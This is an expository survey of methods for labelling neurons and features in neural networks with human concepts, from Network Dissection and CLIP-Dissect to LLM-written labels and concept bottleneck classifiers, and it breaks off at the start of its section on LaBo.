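# Labelling neurons with human concepts, and using language models to supply the concepts

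## Neurons, concepts and models that match images with text

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers consist of units. A unit is any part of the network that gives one number per input, and that number is the unit's activation for the input. The simplest unit is a neuron, which adds up weighted numbers from the layer before it and puts the sum through a simple function. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each layer slides small filters across the picture, and the unit is a channel: the grid of numbers that one filter produces, averaged over the grid when a single number is needed. (Much of the literature says "neuron" for a channel as well.)

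Labelling a unit means finding a word or short phrase, such as "striped fur", for the concept, or property of the input, that activates it. To look for this concept, researchers run probing images through the network and record how strongly each unit responds to each image. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method for image models, formally defines the task as a function from the numbered neurons of a layer to a set of texts.

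Labelling neurons is meant to help engineers explain a network's behaviour. They can write down the arithmetic of every neuron exactly, but Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that they do not know why this arithmetic produces the behaviour they observe, which makes faults hard to diagnose, fix or rule out. For example, a classifier that relies on captions printed across its training photographs might contain a unit that activates on printed text. A label on that unit could help someone find the problem before the classifier is given photographs without captions and fails.

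### Why a unit may have no name

Training adjusts a network until its outputs are right. Usually nothing in training pushes a unit towards a property with an English name, so it is a little surprising that many units seem to have one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 and described units that each respond to curves at a particular angle, and another that responds to dog heads in any pose. Their evidence for the curve units was unusually thorough. They checked the units' responses to synthetic curves, rotated images until one unit stopped responding and its neighbour responded instead, and set a network's weights by hand to detect curves, which produced much the same behaviour.

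The same network contains a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the unit as strongly as possible, and these showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a subtle visual likeness between cats and cars. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and any single short label for it is at best partly right.

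The usual explanation is superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a layer of *n* neurons reacts to far more than *n* properties of the input, the average neuron must react to more than one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how a network can represent more properties than it has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. So a network can give each property its own direction, spread across many neurons. This causes some interference, since the presence of one property also looks like the faint presence of several others, but it does little harm if the properties rarely occur together. In their smallest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five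 properties in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important properties when all five were common, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were rare.

If large networks do the same thing, the items that can be named are directions in the space of activations rather than individual neurons. Many researchers therefore first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations through many rarely active units, and then label those units, known as sparse features.

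Whether large networks really are like this is now in dispute, and one of the people disputing it helped to write *Zoom In*. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that he and others had misread InceptionV1. On his account, flaws in that network's design overloaded its late layers, and weak tools made the result look worse. With later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he finds that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. (He calls the essay a working hypothesis.)

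For language models the evidence is more mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. But its sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

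Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to a language model's output rather than what activates it. They found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of what activates it leaves out "John". Whichever side of this debate is right, a label can describe what activates a neuron reasonably well and still miss what the neuron does for the network.

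### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) started the automatic labelling of units in image models. It combined five existing collections of annotated images into a dataset called Broden. Most concepts are labelled pixel by pixel, and a pixel can have several labels, so part of a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. The method then treats each unit as if it were a crude program for outlining one of these concepts, and finds the concept it outlines best.

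1. Run every Broden image *x* through the network and keep the unit's activation map, the grid of numbers showing where in the image the unit responded.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotation, filling in values by interpolation, and mark the pixels at or above the threshold. Call the marked region $M_k(x)$ for unit *k*.
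4. For every concept *c*, compare this region with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry the label *c*.

The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels that are in both regions, and the denominator counts the pixels that are in at least one. Both sums run over the whole dataset, except for images with no labels of the relevant category. A score of 1 means that the regions coincide everywhere, and 0 means that they never overlap. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, but Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector of that concept only if the score exceeds 0.04.

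That cut-off is low. Two regions of equal size meet it once they share about 8 percent of their area. It has to be low partly because the unit's region from step 2 covers only around 0.5 percent of all pixels. A colour that fills a tenth of all pixels could therefore never score much above 0.05, even if the unit activated on nothing else. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors. But the ranking of networks stayed the same, and they mainly wanted the number for that ranking.

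They also checked whether it makes sense to name single units, since random mixtures of units might match concepts equally well. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise places, and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotated layer carries the same information, and a suitably adjusted network classifies just as well from it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. So in that network, at least, individual units matched human concepts better than random mixtures did, and not just because there were many concepts to choose from.

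The method has two limits, and most later work tries to overcome one or both. Annotation is laborious, because somebody has to outline every concept in enough images. Labels can also come only from a fixed list of concepts, so a unit that responds to something understandable but absent from Broden gets a poor score or a misleading label. One AlexNet unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk". Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37 percent in the first, because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe what the first-layer units respond to.

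Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, expanded the set of possible labels by joining Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search builds a formula one concept at a time and keeps the ten best candidates by IoU at each step. This search can miss the best formula, but *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents one that is guaranteed to find it. With formulas of up to ten concepts, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. One unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring" responds to many kinds of sports grounds, though not football fields. Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 units and judged 31 percent of the units polysemantic. The formulas can only combine concepts that the annotators outlined, so a unit for vertical rails, which nobody had annotated, was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

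Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, dropped the fixed list. For some 20,000 units in seven networks they collected the 15 images that activate each unit most, highlighted the active regions, and asked three people per unit what the regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on the answers. Their method, MILAN, proposes descriptions *d* for a new unit with highlighted regions *E* and picks the one with the highest value of

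$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these regions that way. The second, with $\lambda$ set to 0.2, penalises descriptions that people give to many different units, and so favours specific ones like "splashes of water" over bland ones. This method needs no fixed vocabulary, but it relies on 60,000 human descriptions, and the captioner can misdescribe things they did not cover, as when it mistook brass instruments for noodle dishes.

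### How CLIP compares an image with a phrase

A way to score any phrase against any image, without annotating either, would remove both limits. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) supplied one with CLIP, an image–text model made of two networks. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them.

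CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, without manual labels for the objects in each image or their positions. It computes the similarity of every image in the batch to every text, about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. It uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. The training objective is to pick out each image's own text from all the texts in the batch, and each text's own image from all the images. Over many batches, this pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes the rest apart.

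To compare a new image with some phrases, one computes the image's vector *I* and the phrases' vectors $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ and takes the cosines. To choose among the phrases, CLIP converts the cosines into probabilities:

$$p(t_j \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s \cos(I, T_j)\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(s \cos(I, T_m)\big)}$$

Here *s* is a scaling factor that CLIP learns in training, capped at 100. At that cap, a phrase whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as probable. The probabilities are relative to the other phrases on the list, so a phrase with a high probability may still describe the image poorly. When the phrases were the names of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs), CLIP classified 76.2 percent of images correctly without training on any of ImageNet's own examples.

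The wording of a label also affects CLIP's accuracy. "Crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. Putting the label into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, probably because captions on the internet are seldom single words. Radford and colleagues also found CLIP weak at counting objects and at several specialised tasks, such as classifying satellite images.

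The similarity can also mislead when used as a concept score, a number for how strongly a concept is present in an image. CLIP learned which texts go with which images, so a phrase about beaks may match a picture of a bird nearly as well when the beak is hidden behind a leaf.

### Classifiers that predict through concepts

All the labelling methods so far work on an existing network without changing it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead built the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier of the form $f(g(x))$, where *g* computes a score for each concept on a given list and *f* predicts the class from those scores alone.

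Their bird classifier, for example, uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Given a photograph, *g* scores all 112 attributes, and *f*, a single layer of weights, turns the scores into a species. If the model mistakes a red wing in deep shade for a black one and names the wrong bird, a birdwatcher who can see the wing but does not know the species can correct the colour, and *f* recomputes the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that accuracy improved substantially once several groups of attributes had been corrected.

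The two parts can be trained separately, one after the other, or jointly. Before any corrections, joint training did best of the three on the birds, getting the species wrong 19.9 percent of the time, though an ordinary network did better at 17.5 percent. Separate training got 24.0 percent wrong but improved more with corrections. All three methods need concept labels during training, so people again have to annotate the data.

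The labels also describe species rather than individual photographs. The original annotators recorded 312 attributes for each photograph, and their answers were noisy. Koh and colleagues cut the list to 112 and settled each attribute by majority vote within a species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that all images of a species then have identical concept labels, and that researchers usually evaluate such models on this version of the data. So *g* can do well on "black wing" by recognising a crow, whether or not the wing is in the picture.

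A unit can be given a name after training, or trained to fit a name chosen in advance. CLIP made both much easier. CLIP-Dissect uses it to label the units of a trained network without annotated images, and LaBo uses it to score concepts that a language model has written. A network that is already trained may have no unit for the concept one hopes to find. Koh and colleagues tried to recover their 112 bird attributes from the activations of an ordinary network, allowing any weighted mixture of neurons, and got 9 percent of them wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck models. A wrong label on an existing unit also doesn't change how the network behaves, so the mistake can't be detected from the network's output. When a unit is trained to fit a name, the classifier does depend on that unit, but the unit may have learned something other than the named concept, as with the crow's wing,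 and the classifier can still be accurate.

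## How the neurons of a trained network are labelled

One can label a unit with CLIP by looking for a phrase that scores high on the images that activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, turned this idea into a method with three inputs: a trained network, a set of probing images and a concept vocabulary. The images need no annotations, so one can choose them independently of the vocabulary. In most experiments the vocabulary was the 20,000 most common English words, and the probing images came from ImageNet, sometimes with images from Broden added.

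### The three steps of CLIP-Dissect

1. Use CLIP to turn each probing image $x_i$ into a vector $I_i$ and each concept $t_j$ into a vector $T_j$. Put their inner products $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$ into a matrix $P$ with a row for every image and a column for every concept.
2. Run the same images through the network. For each image, average the activation map of unit $k$ into a single number. These averages, in the order of the images, form the unit's vector $q_k$.
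3. Compare $q_k$ with every column of $P$, and label the unit with the concept whose column is most similar.

The comparison is possible because a column of $P$ and the vector $q_k$ both contain one number per image. The column for "striped" holds CLIP's estimate of how well that word suits each image, and $q_k$ holds the unit's response to each image. Only the images connect the two, so a label can even name something that none of the images shows. With a probing set that contained no birds, CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled a unit for little blue herons from images of dolphins and dinosaurs.

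The method is fast because $P$ is the same for every unit. Oikarinen and Weng labelled all the units in five layers of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, in 3 minutes and 50 seconds on one graphics processor. For the same job, MILAN took 55 minutes, Network Dissection took more than four hours, and Mu and Andreas's method, which uses logical formulas, took well over 14 hours.

### Four ways to measure similarity

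The third step leaves open how to measure similarity. The obvious measure is the cosine of the angle between $q_k$ and the column, but on units whose meaning is known, it picked the right label only 16 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the best alternative. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. For example, a unit for striped fur might respond strongly to a few hundred of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On the rest, its activations are small and vary for reasons unrelated to stripes. But the cosine adds up a product for every image, so tens of thousands of irrelevant images can outweigh the few hundred that matter.

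Their second measure, rank reorder, uses CLIP's scores for a concept only to rank the images. It reassigns the unit's activations in that order, giving the largest to the image that best matches the concept, the second largest to the next, and so on. If $q_k$ is the original list of activations and $q'_k$ is the reordered list, the similarity is $-\lVert q'_k - q_k \rVert_p$, the negative of the distance between them. It reaches its maximum of zero when CLIP's scores and the unit's activations rank the images identically. Oikarinen and Weng set $p$ to 3 and used only the 5 percent of images that activate the unit most.

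The third measure is weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI. MILAN uses the same formula to choose among descriptions, but trains two models to estimate its terms, whereas CLIP-Dissect computes them from $P$. First, CLIP's similarities for each image become probabilities over the vocabulary, $p(t_m \mid x_i)$, in the usual way, except that a constant $a$ chosen by Oikarinen and Weng takes the place of CLIP's learned scaling factor. Let $B_k$ be the 28 images that activate unit $k$ most. The probability that a concept describes all of them is the product of its probabilities for each, and the similarity is

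$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t_m, q_k) = \log \prod_{x_i \in B_k} p(t_m \mid x_i) \; - \; \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

Because of the product, a concept scores well only if it fits all the images. As in MILAN, the subtracted term lowers the score of labels that fit many units. $p(t_m)$ is the probability that the concept describes the top images of a random unit, which Oikarinen and Weng estimate by averaging the product over all the units in the layer. If $\lambda$ is 1, the whole expression is the logarithm of the concept's fit to this unit's images divided by its average fit across the layer, so a word like "object" may fit every image fairly well and still score near zero.

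WPMI requires someone to decide in advance how many images belong in $B_k$. This is awkward because one unit may have a dozen good examples among the probing images and another several hundred. SoftWPMI, the fourth measure, replaces the fixed cutoff with a probability that each image belongs in $B_k$.

The derivation starts by assuming that there is a true set $B_k$, containing exactly the probing images that show the unit's concept, but that nobody knows which images are in it. Let $X_i$ be 1 if image $x_i$ is in the set and 0 if it is not. The product can then run over all the probing images:

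$$p(t_m \mid B_k) = \prod_i p(t_m \mid x_i)^{X_i}$$

An image outside the set has exponent 0, so it contributes a factor of 1 and changes nothing. Now let $w_i$ be the probability that $x_i$ is in the set. The factor for this image is $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ with probability $w_i$ and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is

$$w_i \, p(t_m \mid x_i) + (1 - w_i) = 1 + w_i \big( p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1 \big)$$

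If membership is independent from image to image, the expected product is the product of the expected factors. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{softwpmi}(t_m, q_k) = \sum_i \log \Big( 1 + w_i \big( p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1 \big) \Big) - \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

where $p(t_m)$ is now the average of these softened products over the layer. If every $w_i$ is 0 or 1, the formula turns back into WPMI. Oikarinen and Weng let $w_i$ fall in a straight line from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to 0 for all others. They used $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, and chose this measure for all their main experiments.

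With those settings, a word can score well under SoftWPMI by closely fitting some of the top images, even if it does not fit them all. Under WPMI, one top image that clearly lacks the concept can bring the product close to zero. Under SoftWPMI, an image's factor can never fall below $1 - w_i$, which is 0.002 for the first image and 0.03 for the hundredth. Nearly all factors are close to that floor because 20,000 words share the probability for each image. If CLIP's vectors have length 1, a word whose cosine with an image is 0.2 above average gets a probability of only about 0.0004. For probabilities that small, the logarithm of each factor is almost linear in the probability, so the first term behaves like a weighted sum rather than a product, with the first image counting about 15 times as much as the hundredth.

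### An example with two images

Suppose that a unit's two top images are a beagle and a tabby cat, and that the vocabulary has four words. CLIP gives the words these probabilities:

| Concept | Beagle | Tabby cat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| pet | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.194 |
| red | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

"Pet" scores highest by a wide margin, although it isn't the best word for either picture. If we delete "pet" from the vocabulary, the probabilities of the other words rise to make up the difference, but "dog" and "cat" rise equally, so they tie. Whichever becomes the label describes only one of the two pictures, and we can't tell from the result that a better word was missing.

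This example leaves out the subtracted term, which could change the label. Suppose many other units in the layer also respond to pets, so that the average product over the layer is 0.1 for "pet" but only 0.005 for "dog" and for "cat". With $\lambda = 1$, "pet" scores lower than either, because it fits this unit only about twice as well as it fits the average unit, while "dog" and "cat" each fit it five times as well. A unit's label therefore depends on the vocabulary and the other units in the layer, as well as on the unit itself.

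### Where CLIP-Dissect goes wrong

CLIP-Dissect returns a word for every unit, even one that responds to no nameable concept. Oikarinen and Weng suggest discarding labels with a SoftWPMI score of 0.16 or less, a threshold they set partly from their own ratings of labels. By that standard, 78 percent of the units they examined in an ImageNet network and 70 percent of those in a place-recognition network have usable labels.

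Some of the errors come from the averaging in the second step, which discards where in the image the unit responded. This causes the most trouble in early layers, where units respond to colours and textures. CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. Human annotators made the second mistake too. CLIP-Dissect also missed that a third unit activates on white backgrounds.

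The method is also limited by what CLIP can recognise. Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may not work on networks for specialised tasks such as classifying astronomical images. Another limitation is that the labels are single words. They tried pairs of words, built from the 100 best single words for each unit, and found the results promising but inconsistent and slow to compute.

The most basic limit is that the label describes only the images that activate the unit most. Oikarinen and Weng looked at a wider sample of images for some of the highest-scoring units. The labels fit the top 0.1 percent of images well, but many of the images in the top 1 and 5 percent were only loosely related to them. Labels for colour units fit the wider sample better than labels for object units, perhaps partly because the probing set has few pictures of any particular object, so good examples soon run out.

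### Writing a label instead of choosing one

If the vocabulary may lack the right word, a model can write it instead. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) does this with Describe-and-Dissect, a method that chains together three existing models without training a new one.

It first adds crops to the set of probing images, cut around the regions where the unit responded most, to preserve the location of the response. The image captioner BLIP then describes each of the images and crops that activate the unit most. The language model GPT-3.5 uses these captions to generate five candidate labels for what most of them have in common. For a unit that responds to sharks, the captions might mention a shark in blue water, a diver beside a shark and a shark in an aquarium, and one candidate might be "swimming shark".

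To choose among the five candidates, Bai and colleagues generate ten pictures of each with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and run them all through the network. A candidate does well if its pictures rank high by activation and resemble the real images that activated the unit. This test can expose a caption that only names something common in the probing images. It is less useful when the generator reproduces the associations found in those images. If the generator always draws sharks in blue water, for example, the test cannot distinguish a shark unit from a blue-water unit.

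Human raters picked these labels as the best for a unit more than twice as often as those of the best earlier method. But *LINE* found that the labels did worse than CLIP-Dissect's in a test with generated images, and attributes this to the crops. A small piece of a picture can be hard to recognise, so the captioner describes it vaguely, and the final label becomes something like "various perched creatures".

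Language models don't need captions because their inputs are already text. Bills and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activate a neuron and had it describe what the passages have in common. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the methods that followed, note that few of the descriptions were good, with only about 1,000 scoring 0.8 or more when another model used them to predict the neurons' activations.

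Researchers have since applied the same method to sparse features and, with some extra steps, to attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Feldhus and Kopf report that the descriptions are often too broad and that they change with the wording of the prompt and the model that writes them. The models that write the descriptions may also have a subtler bias. A model might easily detect a neuron's response to the names of cities but miss its response to agreement between subject and verb, and Feldhus and Kopf recommend studying the models for such preferences.

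### Comparing images that do and do not activate a unit

All of these methods use only the images that activate the unit. If cats often sit in cartons, a unit that responds to cartons can end up with the label "cat". An earlier method, FALCON, addressed this problem with images that resemble the activating ones but produce little activation, though mainly for groups of units. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) applies the idea to single units. For each image that strongly activates the unit, the method finds the most similar image, measured with CLIP, on which the unit's activation is below its average. For the carton unit, this will tend to be an image of a cat without a carton.

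They use the pairs twice. First, they show a model that takes both images and text two grids of nine pictures each, one activating and one contrasting, and prompt it for concepts present in the first and absent from the second. Of 600 labels written this way, 529 were distinct, compared with 390 when the model was given only activating images. The labels also fitted better for all but one of the models they tried, by up to 18 percent. They measured fit as the correlation, over real images, between a unit's activations and an image–text model's score for the label.

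The second use is in choosing the label. Let $\phi$ stand for CLIP's vector for an image, scaled to length 1, and let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be an activating image and its partner. Bouanani and colleagues replace the vector of the activating image with

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma \, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle \, \phi(x^-)$$

The subtracted piece is the part of the first vector that points in the direction of the second. With $\gamma = 1$ the formula removes this part completely, and with $\gamma = 0$ it leaves the first vector unchanged. The remainder should represent what the first picture does not share with the second, which here is the carton without the cat. The method then averages the resulting vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose text vector has the largest inner product with the average.

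Their main score for this step measures how strongly a unit responds to generated pictures of its own label, as a share of its highest activation on any probing image. Averaged over four sets of 200 units and three lists of candidate labels, their method scored about 43 percent and CLIP-Dissect 41 percent, a modest but statistically significant gain. Adding written labels to a fixed vocabulary made more difference, raising the score across all the methods they compared by a relative 8 percent when the writer was given only activating images, and by 10 percent when it was also given contrasting ones.

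Subtracting the contrasting images can improve a label or make it worse. Other methods labelled one sparse feature "spider" or "garden spider", but its contrasting images had spiders and insects and no webs, which showed that the feature responds to the web. Another feature responds to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals in the same landscape. The subtraction removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, so the winning label was "elephant tree", a plant. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 gave "African elephant".

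Bouanani and colleagues found the same risk in a model of skin lesions, where activating and contrasting images are nearly identical (average similarity 0.96). Without written labels, full subtraction gave the worst correlation of the five methods they tried. Half-strength subtraction, with labels written from contrasting images, gave the best correlation, 0.25, but CLIP-Dissect reached 0.23, and with only 64 units the difference is small compared with the uncertainty.

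A sparse feature of CLIP can be named without example images. Each feature has a direction in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, so its name can be the phrase whose vector lies closest to that direction. *INSIGHT* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) refines this method for a sparse autoencoder whose features run from coarse to fine. A fine feature such as "leatherback turtle" encodes only what the coarser feature "turtle" leaves out, so its direction alone can be misleading. INSIGHT therefore adds the directions of the feature's parents before looking up the name. One feature counts as the parent of another if it is active in at least 75 percent of the places where the other is active, weighted by the strength of the activation. On images with annotated parts, INSIGHT's features matched the parts more closely and more consistently than those of earlier methods, but these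 scores measure where a feature responds, not whether its name is right.

### Searching for a label by trial and error

*LINE* uses the results of each test to guide its search for a concept, whereas Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates only once. LINE keeps a scoreboard of concepts, which starts with the five ImageNet class names that activate the unit most and five picked at random. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them is added to the scoreboard as the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one last concept to summarise the top three. The label is the concept with the highest score.

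One published search concerns a unit in a network that recognises places. The scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model first proposed a flat surface as the shared concept, which scored 0.11. In the third round it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no later proposal scored higher. The model tried "iron" and "heavy bar", repeated "dumbbell" and "barbell" although both were already on the scoreboard, and finished with the summary "table-based exercise", which scored 0.66. The search did not explain why a unit for weightlifting should respond so strongly to pool tables.

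The main result comes from the CoSy benchmark, which also generates pictures of each label. Its score is the probability that such a picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. *LINE* averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84 across 100 units in each of six networks. The language model wrote the winning label for about a quarter of the units, and the other winning labels were ImageNet class names from the starting list.

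About half of the improvement came from using a different list of words and testing them directly on the unit, rather than from the written labels. A variant that only picked the best concept on the starting scoreboard already reached 0.90. Some of the remaining gain may be due to the search and the benchmark using the same image generator. With a different generator in the search, the score fell to 0.93.

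A second test in the paper measures the correlation between a unit's activations on real photographs, rather than generated pictures, and an image–text model's score for the label. LINE again did better than CLIP-Dissect, but the average correlations were close to zero, at 0.047 and 0.024. A label can name something that reliably activates a unit and still explain very little of how the unit responds to ordinary images.

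The search also depends on which concepts its models can handle. The generator could not produce useful images of "weighted axis", and it may be unable to produce medical or satellite images at all.

### Logical formulas without human outlines

Network Dissection compares regions, so a concept must appear where the unit responds, not just somewhere in the image. Methods from CLIP-Dissect onwards dropped this comparison. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) restores it, using a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary phrases to outline the concepts. The user writes a list of concepts, and the model assigns each pixel to the one that fits it best. Several lists can describe the same pixels at different levels, such as whole birds and parts of birds.

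From there the method resembles that of Mu and Andreas, with formulas of up to three concepts. Unlike Mu and Andreas, La Rosa and Gilpin divide each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and find a separate formula for each range. A unit can therefore get one label for what activates it strongly and another for what activates it moderately.

They measured success by IoU, the overlap score from Network Dissection. For the strongest activations in a network that recognises places, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. Each method is scored against its own outlines, so the higher average does not prove that the model's outlines are better. For these activations, the two sets of formulas shared only 56 percent of their concepts. Some disagreements are about wording, as when one formula has "CD player" and the other "video player". Others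 are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines.

The case for the method is stronger when nobody has outlined the concepts relevant to a network. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a bird species classifier. Using human outlines meant probing it with photographs of ordinary scenes, which produced labels such as "pool table" and "car" for units in a network that had learned only to tell birds apart. When they used bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts, the average IoU for the strongest activations rose from 0.052 to 0.077.

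A user who suspects that a concept is missing can add it and run the search again. One unit in the places network seemed to respond to shop windows but was labelled with a formula about brand names, because the original list had no word for a shop window. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them and the overlap improved. Adding an irrelevant concept does little harm, because the search usually leaves out concepts that do not match the unit's response. The method still has trouble with visual patterns, which segmentation models rarely learn to outline.

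### More than one concept per unit

For a polysemantic unit, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars, an OR in a formula can list the alternatives, but it treats them as equals. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$\text{activation}(x) \approx \sum_c w_c \, s_c(x)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is the concept score of $c$ in the input $x$, and almost all the weights $w_c$ are zero so that a person can still read the explanation. The explanation of the InceptionV1 unit might be "3 × cat + 2 × car". A linear explanation predicts the activation of one unit from many concepts, which is the reverse of a linear probe, where the activations of many units are used to predict whether a concept is present.

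The sum has to account for weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. Oikarinen and Weng argue that this is necessary because describing only the top inputs is not enough to understand a neuron. The comparison by Bouanani and colleagues shows that the concept that best predicts a unit's behaviour overall need not be the one that activates it most. With a fixed vocabulary, linear explanations correlated best with activations over ordinary images, at 0.28 against 0.24 for CLIP-Dissect. But across all the candidate lists, the labels from linear explanations activated the units less than CLIP-Dissect's did, at 39 percent of the maximum against 41.

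A neuron can also have several separate labels. *LINE* tried this by joining the three best concepts on its scoreboard with "and". The average correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, but the three were sometimes synonyms. This is to be expected because the search builds on the best concept it has found so far, and the paper acknowledges that it can miss a unit's other concepts.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) look for the different concepts a language model's neuron responds to before writing any labels. They collect 1,000 passages from across the top 1 percent of the neuron's activations, rather than only the few strongest, and group them by meaning into five clusters. A language model then labels each cluster from its 20 most activating passages, with the words that activate the neuron in brackets. If the neuron has just one concept, the five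 labels should be nearly the same, so their average similarity measures how polysemantic the neuron is. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic got labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an".

Kopf and colleagues tested this method, which gives each neuron five labels, by generating texts for each label and computing the probability that such a text activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does. The best of a neuron's five labels scored 0.85 on average. When they gave neurons the labels of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, because five labels are more likely than one to include a good one by luck. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65 rather than 0.5. The average label scored 0.65 when it belonged to the neuron and 0.52 when it did not. So the labels are informative,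 but many describe texts that activate the neuron only slightly more than ordinary text does.

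## How classifiers are built on concepts written by a language model

Unlike CLIP-Dissect, which searches for a word to describe a unit, a concept bottleneck model starts with the words. Koh and colleagues needed people to choose the concepts and to record which of them each bird has. From 2022 on, researchers used existing models for both tasks. A language model writes a list of concepts for each class, and CLIP or a substitute estimates how strongly each concept is present in each image. The classifier still predicts from the concept scores alone, but researchers can build one without anyone looking at the list or the scores.

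### LaBo: from sentences to concepts

In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built one of the first such classifiers with a method called LaBo. For every class, they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, five prompts such as "describe the color of the hen" and collected 500 sentences. This took about five minutes and cost 20 cents per class. Some class names are ambiguous. "Bishop of Llandaff" is a flower, but GPT-3 wrote about bishops, so for specialised collections they also named the kind of thing in the prompt, here "flower".

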